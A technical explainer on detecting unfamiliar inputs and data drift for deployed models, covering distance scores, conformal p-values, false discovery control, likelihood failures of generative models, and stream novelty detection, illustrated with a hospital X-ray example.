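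**Classifier confidence** needs no historical data at prediction time. The usual score is one minus the model's highest class probability, so a prediction with 97% confidence scores 0.03. But confidence measures how sure the model is of its choice of class, not whether the input is familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier for cats and dogs can be confident about an aeroplane if the picture has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Conversely, an ordinary but ambiguous X-ray may have a highest class probability of only 50%.

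### Comparisons on modern embeddings

Müller and Hein compared scores on 44 image classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each score, they set a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar images it accepted. They averaged the results over five collections of unfamiliar images.

| Score | Unfamiliar images accepted |
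|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 52.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, embeddings divided by their length | 34.9% |

Dividing each embedding by its length helped on 41 of the 44 classifiers. Images with little variation, such as plain black ones, tend to have short embeddings, and for many classifiers short embeddings get low Mahalanobis scores whether or not the image is familiar. On one classifier, the correction reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 95.5% to 44.5%. The best score in the table still accepts over a third of unfamiliar images.

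In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) ran a similar comparison on 12 text datasets, using 33 embeddings that came mostly from large language models. The table gives the average AUROC over all the embeddings, then the average with the best embedding for each dataset.

| Score | All embeddings | Best embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| Local outlier factor | 78.3% | 88.2% |
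| Nearest-neighbour distance, $k = 3$ | 77.7% | 90.7% |
| Isolation forest | 68.0% | 80.5% |

Picking the best embedding after seeing the results makes every score look better than it would in use. Still, the choice of embedding shifted results by 10 to 13 percentage points, while the top three scores were within about one point of each other on average. Isolation forest performed worst, which fits Seldon's advice to use it on tables with a small or moderate number of features.

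The embedding also has to separate anomalies from historical inputs. In one of the datasets, the history was positive film reviews and the anomalies were negative ones. Nearest-neighbour distance averaged only 56.8% on that dataset, perhaps because both kinds of review discuss the same subjects in similar words.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores and found that the best one depended on the network and the size of the shift. For an older type of image network, scores based on the classifier's raw outputs worked best when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training images, but scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the difference grew. For vision transformers, a newer type, the best scores were mainly those that measure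 the error in rebuilding an embedding from a few components, so reconstruction can work well on embeddings even though it fails on pixels.

They also tested the correction from Müller and Hein. On small images, it improved Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons for the older network and 61% for the transformers, but the corrected distance was rarely among the best scores. On ImageNet classifiers, the corrected distance was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other score. An engineer choosing a score should therefore test several on the deployed model's own embeddings, using both known anomalies and rare but legitimate inputs.

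No score can recover information that the embedding has lost. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the training task hadn't required the network to learn the differences between dogs and cats. They also found that, in larger models, limiting the distance to the most useful components raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the useful components differed between kinds of anomaly, so an engineer would have to know in advance which kind to look for. An embedding from a general-purpose network may keep more of the relevant detail, but its distances reflect less directly what the deployed model uses.

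### Three meanings of "anomalous"

Engineers use "anomalous" for inputs that are rare under the historical distribution, for inputs that are far from every historical example, and for inputs outside what the model was built to handle, such as a child's case given to a pneumonia classifier built for adults.

| Input | Rare | Far from every example | Outside the intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray of a 97-year-old, with a few similar ones in the archive | Yes | No | No |
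| Adult's X-ray from a new scanner that the developers allowed for | Yes | Yes | No |
| X-ray of a 15-year-old that looks like an adult's | No | No | Yes |
| Photograph of a cat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A mixture's weighted density measures how rare an input is, so it can flag the 97-year-old's X-ray. Nearest-neighbour distance with a small $k$ measures how far an input is from past examples, so it accepts that X-ray but flags those from the new scanner. Neither method can reliably flag the 15-year-old's X-ray, because it resembles thousands of others.

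A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions that its developers intend it to handle. A model can fail inside this domain or work outside it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should look for the inputs that the model gets wrong, which it calls "out-of-model-scope". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the same term for inputs that lack the internal features that the model's predictions depend on.

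Guérin and colleagues show why unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions need separate treatment. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. A monitor that rejected every image at the first step would discard four correct predictions for each error it prevented. In Seldon's *Deployment* example, a detector in live use flags a noisy image that the classifier still labels correctly. A model can also misclassify an image that closely resembles its training data.

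Distance scores are therefore best for finding unfamiliar inputs, and known limits on a model's use need explicit rules. If the hospital records each patient's age, a check for patients under 18 will flag the 15-year-old.

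## Setting the cut-off for an anomalous input

A per-input score ranks inputs from ordinary to unusual, but an engineer must still choose the score above which the system abstains or calls a reviewer. A Mahalanobis distance of 31 means little by itself. Conformal p-values convert any score to a scale where the cut-off is also the false-alarm rate.

### Conformal p-values

The method compares a new input's score with the scores of a calibration sample, which consists of historical inputs kept out of fitting. With $n$ calibration inputs,

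$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as extreme}}{n + 1}$$

Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration X-rays, and four of them score at least as high as a new one. The new X-ray's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the hospital flags every X-ray with a p-value of 0.005 or less, it will flag at most 0.5% of ordinary X-rays on average.

If the new X-ray is ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top five. This holds for any scoring method, but a bad one will rarely give real anomalies a small p-value. The added 1 counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that outscored the whole calibration sample would have a p-value of zero, which no finite sample can justify.

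The count assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely. Independent inputs from one unchanging distribution satisfy this. Data collected over time or across locations often do not, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, which describes a software package for the method. Drift also breaks the assumption. If a new scanner makes all ordinary X-rays score higher, the hospital will flag far more than 0.5% of them.

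The calibration sample also has to be free of anomalies. If it contains five identical blank scans, every new blank scan gets the same anomaly score as those five and a p-value of at least 0.006, so the hospital never flags one.

The 0.5% is an average over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital has only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021), the false-alarm rate for a given calibration sample follows a beta distribution. With 999 inputs and a cut-off of 0.005, the true rate lies between about 0.2% and 0.9% for 90% of samples. Bates and colleagues propose raising the p-values so that the true rate is no higher than the stated rate for at least 90% of calibration samples, or another chosen share. With 1,000 calibration inputs, this correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest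 possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.005, so the hospital will catch fewer anomalies.

### Why most flags can be false

Most flags can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. Say the hospital's network receives 10,000 X-rays a day, of which ten are real anomalies. A cut-off of 0.005 flags about 50 of the 9,990 ordinary X-rays. If it also catches eight of the ten anomalies, reviewers receive about 58 flagged X-rays, and only 14% of them are anomalous.

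A cut-off of 0.001 would reduce the false flags to about ten. If the system still caught eight anomalies, 44% of its flags would be correct, but a stricter cut-off usually misses more anomalies. Rarer anomalies have to differ more from ordinary inputs for the flags to be worth reviewing.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false, about 86% in the example above. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure lets an engineer set a target for it, $\alpha$, and then finds the cut-off from the data:

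1. Sort the p-values of all $m$ inputs in the batch from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$.
3. Flag the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values.

A cut-off of $t$ flags at most about $mt$ ordinary inputs. If it flags $k$ inputs in total, the share of false flags is at most about $mt/k$, so keeping that share at or below $\alpha$ requires $t \le \alpha k/m$.

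With 10,000 X-rays and a 10% target, flagging eight X-rays requires their p-values to be at most 0.1 × 8/10,000, or 0.00008. The smallest conformal p-value with $n$ calibration X-rays is $1/(n+1)$, so the hospital needs at least 12,499 of them. With only 999, the smallest p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 X-rays outscore the entire calibration sample. On a typical day, only the ten anomalies and about ten ordinary X-rays could do so, so the procedure would almost certainly flag nothing, however obvious the anomalies were.

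A calibration set of 12,499 X-rays is only just large enough, because each of the eight anomalies must score higher than every X-ray in the set to be detected. With 99,999, an anomaly can still be detected when up to seven calibration X-rays score higher.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, calculated how sharp this limit can be. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and a 10% target, a perfect score finds every anomaly if the batch contains ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if it contains five.

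All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration sample, so they are not independent. If that sample happens to contain unusually low scores, every p-value in the batch will tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still meets its target on average. But Fisher's method, which combines a batch's p-values to test whether it contains any anomalies, can give far too many false alarms. When a large batch has three times as many inputs as the calibration sample, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 20.5% of the time.

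Meeting the target does not guarantee many discoveries. Bates and colleagues tested isolation forest scores on seven datasets with a 20% target, using a version of the procedure that also estimates how many inputs are ordinary. The table shows five of the datasets. The last column shows results with their correction for an unlucky calibration sample.

| Dataset | False share of flags | Anomalies found | Anomalies found with correction |
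|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| ALOI | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

One input in ten was anomalous in these tests. The results would probably be worse at the hospital's rate of one in 1,000.

AUROC, which most comparisons of scores report, is a poor guide to these results because it averages over all possible cut-offs, including useless ones. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested three detectors on eight datasets, with 2,000 calibration inputs and five anomalies in each batch of 100. On one dataset, isolation forest had an AUROC of 97.0% but found 4.2% of anomalies. On another, a histogram-based detector had an AUROC of 86.7% and found 33.5%. The histogram-based detector scored 42% of anomalies above 99.5% of ordinary inputs, compared with 21% for isolation forest. Across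 all 24 combinations of detector and dataset, this share had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of anomalies found, compared with 0.43 for AUROC. The share is therefore a better basis for choosing a score, although measuring it requires labelled anomalies, and future anomalies may look different.

Whether the procedure flags an input also depends on the rest of the batch. In the same tests, isolation forest found a lone anomaly in 28% of batches of ten inputs but only 7% of batches of 100 on the median dataset, even though the anomaly's p-value was the same. Engineers should therefore decide how to group inputs into batches before looking at the results. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead derives upper limits on the share of flags that are false, which hold for all cut-offs at once.

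A system that has to decide whether to abstain before anyone acts on a prediction cannot wait for a full batch. There are versions of the procedure for inputs that arrive one at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that they are more conservative because they cannot use later p-values. A simple option is to use a fixed cut-off for immediate decisions and the batch procedure for a daily list of cases to review.

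Drift can push the false share well above the target. In one of Hennhöfer and Preisach's tests with a strong shift, the median false share was about 25% instead of 10%. A possible correction is to give more weight to calibration inputs of a kind that has become more common, but this can reduce the share of anomalies found. Under a milder shift, the median share found fell from 9.9% to 5.2% when the weights had to be estimated. Weighting also can't help with ordinary inputs that the calibration sample lacks, such as X-rays from a new scanner, so the hospital needs new calibration data for those.

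### One cut-off or one per cluster

A single cut-off can have the right false-alarm rate overall and the wrong rate for every cluster. Suppose 90% of a hospital's X-rays are of chests and 10% are of hands, and the score is the Euclidean distance from the nearest cluster's centre. For simplicity, let the embedding have one dimension, with a standard deviation of 1 for chests and 3 for hands.

| | Cut-off for chests | Cut-off for hands | Ordinary chests flagged | Ordinary hands flagged |
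|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 4.9 | 4.9 | Almost none | 10% |
| One per cluster | 2.6 | 7.7 | 1% | 1% |

Both options flag 1% of ordinary X-rays overall. With one cut-off, nearly all the false alarms are hand X-rays. A chest X-ray at a distance of 4 passes, even though only about one in 16,000 ordinary chest X-rays is that far out. Mahalanobis distance removes this problem if each cluster has its own covariance matrix, but not if all clusters share one.

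To set separate cut-offs, an engineer assigns each calibration input to its nearest cluster and computes a new input's p-value using only the calibration inputs in its own cluster. However, rare clusters have few calibration inputs. A cut-off of 0.005 needs at least 199 in each cluster, because the smallest possible p-value with 199 is 1/200, or 0.005. A cluster with 1% of the inputs would have only about ten in a sample of 999, so its smallest possible p-value would be about 0.09 and the system could never flag anything in it. Getting 199 for that cluster would take about 20,000 calibration inputs in total. Until a hospital has that many, it can pool its rare clusters or send their X-rays to a reviewer.

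Context other than clusters also matters. A weight of 70 kilograms is ordinary among all patients but not for a five-year-old. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) notes that ordinary conformal p-values are generally ineffective for such cases and uses weighted ones that account for context. The proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works does not apply to weighted p-values, so the method needs an adapted procedure.

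### When unfamiliar images look more likely

Calibration controls false alarms, but it cannot correct a score that ranks anomalies as ordinary. The best-known example of such a score is the likelihood from generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data and can often calculate how likely a new input is under it. Since the 1990s, researchers have suggested flagging inputs with a low likelihood as anomalies.

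Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a cut-off on likelihood can fail completely. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a more likely image. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore assigned a typical house number a likelihood about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

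The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, a conformal cut-off on this score would still flag the intended share of ordinary images, but it would miss nearly all the house numbers.

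Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that ordinary inputs need not lie where the density is highest. For example, if each input consists of 3,072 independent values from a bell curve centred at zero with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest where all the values are zero. But nearly every input lies between 53 and 58 units from that point, because there is so much more space farther out, and an input at the densest point would look like none of the others. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, which also flags inputs whose likelihood is too high. This worked in several of the difficult cases, but it can't separate two kinds of image whose likelihoods overlap.

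*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most common when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. Some later methods correct for an image's complexity, and others compare the likelihoods from two models. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five such families. The problem persists, and *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained generative models mostly detected unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones.

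Li and colleagues argue that improving the model of familiar data cannot fully solve this, because the best score also depends on what the unfamiliar data look like. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, in effect ranks inputs by how far right they lie, which gives 92%, the highest possible. But if the unfamiliar inputs were centred at −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 8%, while the perfect model's would stay at 86%. The perfect model is therefore the safer choice in this example for an engineer who does not know which anomalies to expect.

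### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would let many wrong predictions through, because models also make errors on familiar inputs. For example, a model might receive 9,900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar inputs a day and be right on 97% of the familiar ones and half of the unfamiliar ones. It would make 297 errors on familiar inputs and 50 on unfamiliar ones. Rejecting all 100 unfamiliar inputs would prevent 50 errors but also discard 50 correct predictions, and 86% of the errors would remain.

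Guérin and colleagues measured this effect on three image collections, using the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect detector. When the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the model had never learned, every prediction on them was wrong, but the detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or pixelated versions of familiar ones. These tests included whole collections of unfamiliar images, so the share of missed errors would be much higher in a system that rarely receives them.

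*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose cut-offs, adopts the standard of judging a monitor by the wrong predictions it rejects. The choice of standard affects which method looks best. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs did worse at finding wrong predictions.

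A classifier can also be unsure about familiar inputs, such as photographs that contain several objects. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to distinguish such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 60%. They also tested a common remedy, training the classifier to be uncertain about a set of example outliers. This improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes shown under altered conditions. Adding an extra "none of these" class worked only when the anomalies resembled the examples used in training.

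Some of the reported failures may come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class that the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. But Li and colleagues used different benchmarks, and the paper presents its result as complementary to theirs.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful whenever the model does badly on them. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested a model that classifies recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy fell almost to chance on unfamiliar recordings, so rejecting them lost little. The model's confidence identified these recordings poorly, but it predicted errors on familiar recordings much better than the unfamiliarity score did. The study therefore recommends using both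 measures.

The most sensible approach for most systems is to use two cut-offs. A conformal cut-off on a distance score can catch unfamiliar inputs, and a cut-off on confidence, chosen using labelled historical data, can catch likely errors on familiar ones. Wrong predictions are the better standard for judging the combined system, but an engineer can only count them on inputs with known answers. New kinds of input may not have known answers yet, which is a good reason to keep the unfamiliarity check even if it rejects some correct predictions. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) also argues for evaluating both kinds of failure together.

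Neither cut-off offers much protection against someone trying to deceive the model. A tiny adversarial change to an image can make a classifier confident in a wrong answer, and the altered image may still get an ordinary distance score. A conformal p-value limits how often the system flags ordinary inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will catch anomalies, especially those designed to look ordinary.

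## Reading batch measures and single-input scores together

An aggregate measure can trigger an alarm when no single input is unusual, and a per-input score can flag anomalies that barely change any aggregate measure. An engineer who uses only one of them will therefore miss some problems.

### Two cases in which the measures disagree

Suppose a hospital's archive is half chest X-rays and half hand X-rays. A lung clinic opens nearby, and the live window is now 80% chests and 20% hands. With each cluster as a bin, the PSI is

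$$(0.8 - 0.5)\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + (0.2 - 0.5)\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.141 + 0.275 \approx 0.42$$

This is well above the usual upper limit of 0.25, but every new X-ray resembles thousands in the archive. If each cluster has its own cut-off that flags 0.1% of its ordinary members, the system still flags 0.1% of X-rays.

Now suppose the mix stays half and half, but 20 of the 10,000 X-rays in the window show feet and fall outside both clusters. Those 20 X-rays can change the cumulative distribution of any number the hospital computes from each X-ray by at most 20/10,000, or 0.002. The KS test's 5% critical value for two samples of 10,000 is about 0.019, so reaching it would take nearly 200 foot X-rays, ignoring sampling variation. The tests in *Failing Loudly* likewise detected far fewer shifts when only 10% of the images had changed.

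A per-input rule handles this case easily. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it flags about ten ordinary X-rays. If it also flags all 20 X-rays of feet, about two-thirds of its flags are correct.

*Q&A* (2021), from the monitoring software company Evidently AI, recommends designing drift detectors to ignore a single broken input and outlier detectors to react before unusual inputs have accumulated.

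### The four combinations

Some ordinary inputs always exceed the cut-off, so the table compares the number of flags with the usual number instead of with zero.

| Batch alarm | Flagged inputs | Likely causes | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Usual number | No change, or a change that inputs cannot reveal, such as concept shift | Keep checking predictions against labels as they arrive |
| Yes | Usual number | Familiar inputs in new proportions, or a weekly or seasonal cycle | Find which clusters grew and check the model's past accuracy on them |
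| No | More than usual | A few inputs of a new kind, or an occasional fault | Withhold predictions on the flagged inputs and have someone look at them |
| Yes | More than usual | A new scanner, a change of units or a new group of users | Check the data pipeline, then see whether the flagged inputs resemble each other |

When the batch measure raises an alarm and some single inputs are also flagged, it helps to remove the flagged inputs from both the batch and the reference sample, using the same rule, and recompute the measure. If the alarm disappears, the flagged inputs caused it. Even one faulty record can do this when the measure is Wasserstein distance. If the alarm remains, the inputs that weren't flagged have shifted too.

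The number of flags can also rise without any anomalies if all clusters share one cut-off. In the earlier example, a shared cut-off flagged almost no ordinary chest X-rays but 10% of ordinary hand X-rays. If hand X-rays went from 10% to 50% of the total, the share of X-rays flagged would rise from 1% to 5%, and someone using the table would wrongly suspect a new kind of input. Giving each cluster its own cut-off prevents this.

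### Testing the scores as a batch

The easiest way to connect the two measures is to count the flags in each window. The hospital expects about ten flags in a window of 10,000 X-rays, and chance produces 16 or more in about 5% of windows. With the 20 X-rays of feet, the count is about 30, and chance would produce a count that high in roughly one in four million windows. Even ten X-rays of feet would raise the count to 16 or more about 93% of the time, provided the rule catches them all.

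The true false-alarm rate depends on the calibration sample, so estimating the usual number of flags from past windows is safer than calculating it from the nominal rate.

Counting flags at one cut-off can miss a change that moves many scores without pushing them past it. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) uses ten cut-offs on a classifier's confidence and checks how many inputs in a window pass each one. In one example, an ImageNet classifier was given 1,000 photographs of unfamiliar objects. The share that passed was still normal at the cut-off that 90% of ordinary photographs pass, so a monitor that only counted inputs below that cut-off would have missed the change. The share was abnormally low at stricter cut-offs, with the largest gap around the one that 40% normally pass.

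Bar-Shalom and colleagues also compared the average confidence in the window with the average in the reference sample. With windows of 50 images and ResNet50, this gave an AUROC of 71% for telling shifted windows from unshifted ones, compared with 87% for KS tests on the class probabilities and 95% for their own method. With 1,000 images, comparing averages reached only 88%, while the KS tests reached 100%. They left out stronger per-input scores because these took too long to compute, so the result is weak evidence about distance scores.

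Testing the whole distribution of scores avoids having to choose cut-offs. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) is an early example, which monitored the confidence of classifiers trained on nine of the ten MNIST digits. Each sequence contained 1,000 confidence values from familiar digits, followed by 1,000 in which the missing digit also appeared, either suddenly or gradually. The detector tries every split of the values so far into "before" and "after", and reports a change when the two sides of the best split differ enough.

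After an alarm, the method shows the engineer up to ten images whose confidence values have become more common since the change. In many of the test conditions, the digit missing from the training data made up 60% or more of these images on average. The classifiers were sometimes more confident about this digit than about familiar ones, so searching only for low-confidence images would have overlooked some examples of it.

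*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) uses an autoencoder's reconstruction errors both to detect drift in batches and to flag single inputs from a new class. The drift detector repeatedly compares 30 errors from the latest batch of 200 inputs with 30 reference errors. The method flags a single input if its error is of a size that was rare at the start. It does this with a separate copy of the autoencoder, because the drift detector retrains its own after every alarm and might soon learn to reconstruct the new class well.

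In her experiments on artificial data, new classes were harder to detect than shifts in known classes, especially when few inputs came from the new class. With well-separated classes, the rule flagged 92% to 95% of inputs from new classes, but also about 15% of familiar inputs. At that rate, the hospital's window would produce about 1,500 false flags, while containing only 20 foot X-rays. New classes were much more common in the streams she used to test flagging, and a hospital would need a far stricter cut-off. The drift test also detects only increases in error, so it could miss a frozen camera that keeps sending one easily reconstructed picture.

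Tests on scores can also miss the move from 50% to 80% chest X-rays. A distance score measures how far an input is from its nearest cluster but not which cluster that is. If distances have the same distribution in both clusters, changing the mix doesn't change the overall distribution of scores, so the hospital also needs to track each cluster's share.

### What averaging scores conceals

An average score can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose a faulty scanner sends some blurred images, which get high scores, and also resends one very typical image many times, which gets a low score each time. The average can stay the same even though both problems are serious.

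Averages also dilute rare anomalies. If the 20 X-rays of feet each score six standard deviations above normal, they raise the average of 10,000 scores by only 0.012 standard deviations. The averages of two samples of this size typically differ by about 0.014 standard deviations by chance.

A change confined to one cluster can disappear in the same way. Say a cluster holds 50 of the 1,000 inputs in both the reference sample and the live window, and its average score rises by one standard deviation. The overall average then rises by 0.05, barely more than its standard error of 0.045. Within the cluster, the rise is five times the standard error, so a test on that cluster alone would detect it easily.

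*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) supports this approach, although it tracks a model's errors, which require labels, instead of distance scores. Separate detectors for different clusters of the data could pick up local changes that a single detector would dilute. The benefit depended on the clusters reflecting real structure in the data, not just on having more detectors. However, small clusters take a long time to collect enough inputs, and every extra test adds false alarms.

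### Stable feature attributions during drift

Feature attributions are also calculated for each input. TreeSHAP, a common method for models built from decision trees, divides each prediction among the features. For example, age might add 0.10 to one applicant's risk score and subtract 0.05 from another's. Engineers often average the absolute values of these contributions to rank the features, and some treat a change in the ranking as a sign of drift.

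In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) tested how well this works. They trained two kinds of tree-based model on several datasets, added noise to the test data, and compared the most important features before and after. They also ran a domain classifier.

On a survey of American household spending, the domain classifier detected Gaussian noise in every batch, but TreeSHAP's top five features and their order did not change. The attributions therefore failed to show that the inputs had changed. They did not miss a loss of performance, though, since the AUROC of one model, a random forest, stayed at 87%.

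Two other results are more worrying. On an artificial dataset, the same kind of noise reduced the random forest's AUROC from about 95% to 85%. On the spending survey, a different kind of noise reduced the other model's AUROC from 85% to 79%. In both cases, the model's top five features again stayed in the same order.

The researchers also altered age and race in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The table shows the random forest's results for the two groups they compared, before and after the stronger alteration. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who the model predicted would reoffend.

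| Group | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.8% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Privileged | 10.2% | 36.2% | 68.0% | 63.6% |

Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the change, so an auditor who checked only those features would have had no warning from age. The gap between the groups grew by about 6.5 percentage points, and the false positive rate rose sharply in both groups. Overall accuracy also barely reflects these changes, because fewer missed reoffenders partly offset the extra false positives. In live use, the hospital or court would need labels to compute these rates.

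Zafar and colleagues propose adding a surrogate model, a single decision tree that imitates the original model. The tree's top five features changed in 19 of 22 combinations of data, noise and model. However, a decision tree can change considerably when refitted to another sample from the same distribution, so drift may not explain all of these changes.

The full framework raises an alert if any of its signals does, and it raised one in all 22 combinations. Every combination contained drift, so the experiments don't measure how often the framework would give a false alarm. The paper acknowledges this risk and suggests further tests to measure it. It is good evidence against relying on stable attributions alone, but without those tests it does not support using the framework's alerts in production.

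### Finding the inputs behind a batch alarm

After a batch alarm, an engineer needs examples to look at. Many aggregate measures are sums, so the engineer can rank the parts by how much they contribute. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* splits the total by category to show where the drift lies. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) similarly divides a Wasserstein distance among features or groups of inputs.

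The cluster that contributes most to the PSI may not contain the most useful examples. In the hospital's PSI of 0.42, hand X-rays contribute 0.275 and chest X-rays 0.141, because the share of hand X-rays changed by a larger factor. But the live window has fewer hand X-rays than before, and the extra patients are in the chest cluster. An engineer should therefore look at both clusters and note which one grew.

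Other methods rank individual inputs. In *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026) train a domain classifier on inputs from before and after the change, then use conformal p-values to test whether they can rule out either period for each input. If they can, the input probably belongs to a part of the data that changed.

This worked with 60 images from each period, where ten of those 120 images came from changed classes. A subtler test used photographs of tench, a kind of fish, with their heads facing one way before the change and the other way afterwards. The researchers needed 250 images from each period, 98 of them showing the fish, because no method beat guessing with fewer images. Hinder and colleagues leave the case of very few changed inputs to future work. A per-input score is the better tool when only 20 of 10,000 inputs are X-rays of feet.

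Ranking individual inputs also works poorly when only the proportions have changed. With equal-sized samples, the hospital has 80 live chest X-rays for every 50 in the reference sample, so even a perfect classifier can give a chest X-ray only a 62% chance (80/130) of being live. It cannot identify the extra chest X-rays because they are all ordinary, so the useful finding is the growth of the chest cluster.

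### When unknown inputs form a new group

A single flagged input could be a fault, a rare case or the first example of something new. Novelty detection methods for data streams, where inputs arrive continuously, wait for similar inputs to help tell these apart. An early method, OLINDDA (Spinosa, de Carvalho and Gama, 2009), clusters the inputs that do not fit its current model and accepts a cluster as a new concept only if its members are close together and numerous enough.

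MINAS, a later method by de Faria, de Leon Ferreira Carvalho and Gama (2016), in *MINAS*, extends this to several known classes and several new ones at once:

1. Represent each known class by a set of small clusters.
2. Assign each new input to the nearest cluster if it lies within that cluster's radius. Otherwise, mark it as unknown and put it in a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds enough inputs, divide them into groups.
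4. Keep a group only if it has a minimum number of members and is cohesive.
5. Add the group to the model, either as an extension of a known class or as a new pattern, depending on its distance from the nearest existing cluster.

To test whether a group is cohesive, MINAS calculates

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the group's spread around its own centre and $b$ is the distance from that centre to the nearest existing cluster's centre. The result must be above zero. Suppose the 20 foot X-rays have a spread of 1 and their centre is 9 from the nearest cluster's. They score (9 − 1)/9, or 0.89, and pass. The ten false flags are scattered around the edges of the chest and hand clusters. If they have a spread of 6 and their centre is only 4 from the nearest cluster's, they score (4 − 6)/6, or −0.33, and stay in the buffer.

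In its standard setting, MINAS treats a group as an extension if its distance from the nearest cluster is at most 1.1 times that cluster's spread. With a spread of 2, the limit is 2.2, so the foot X-rays count as a new pattern. This step is the method's main weakness. On artificial data with 20 classes, MINAS often correctly marked inputs from new classes as unknown but then added them to known classes.

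The buffer can collect evidence that is too sparse for any single window, but only if it keeps inputs long enough. MINAS regularly deletes old inputs because they may be noise. If the hospital receives two foot X-rays a day and deletes unknown inputs after five days, the buffer never holds more than ten foot X-rays, so they would never qualify as a group if the minimum size were 15.

The buffer also cannot collect inputs that the model wrongly accepts as familiar. In Komorniczak's tests, MINAS marked about 5% of inputs from new classes as unknown when classes overlapped, compared with 80% to 87% when they were well separated. It wrongly marked only 2% to 3% of familiar inputs as unknown. These figures come from models that could not update during the stream, so they measure the second step, not the full procedure.

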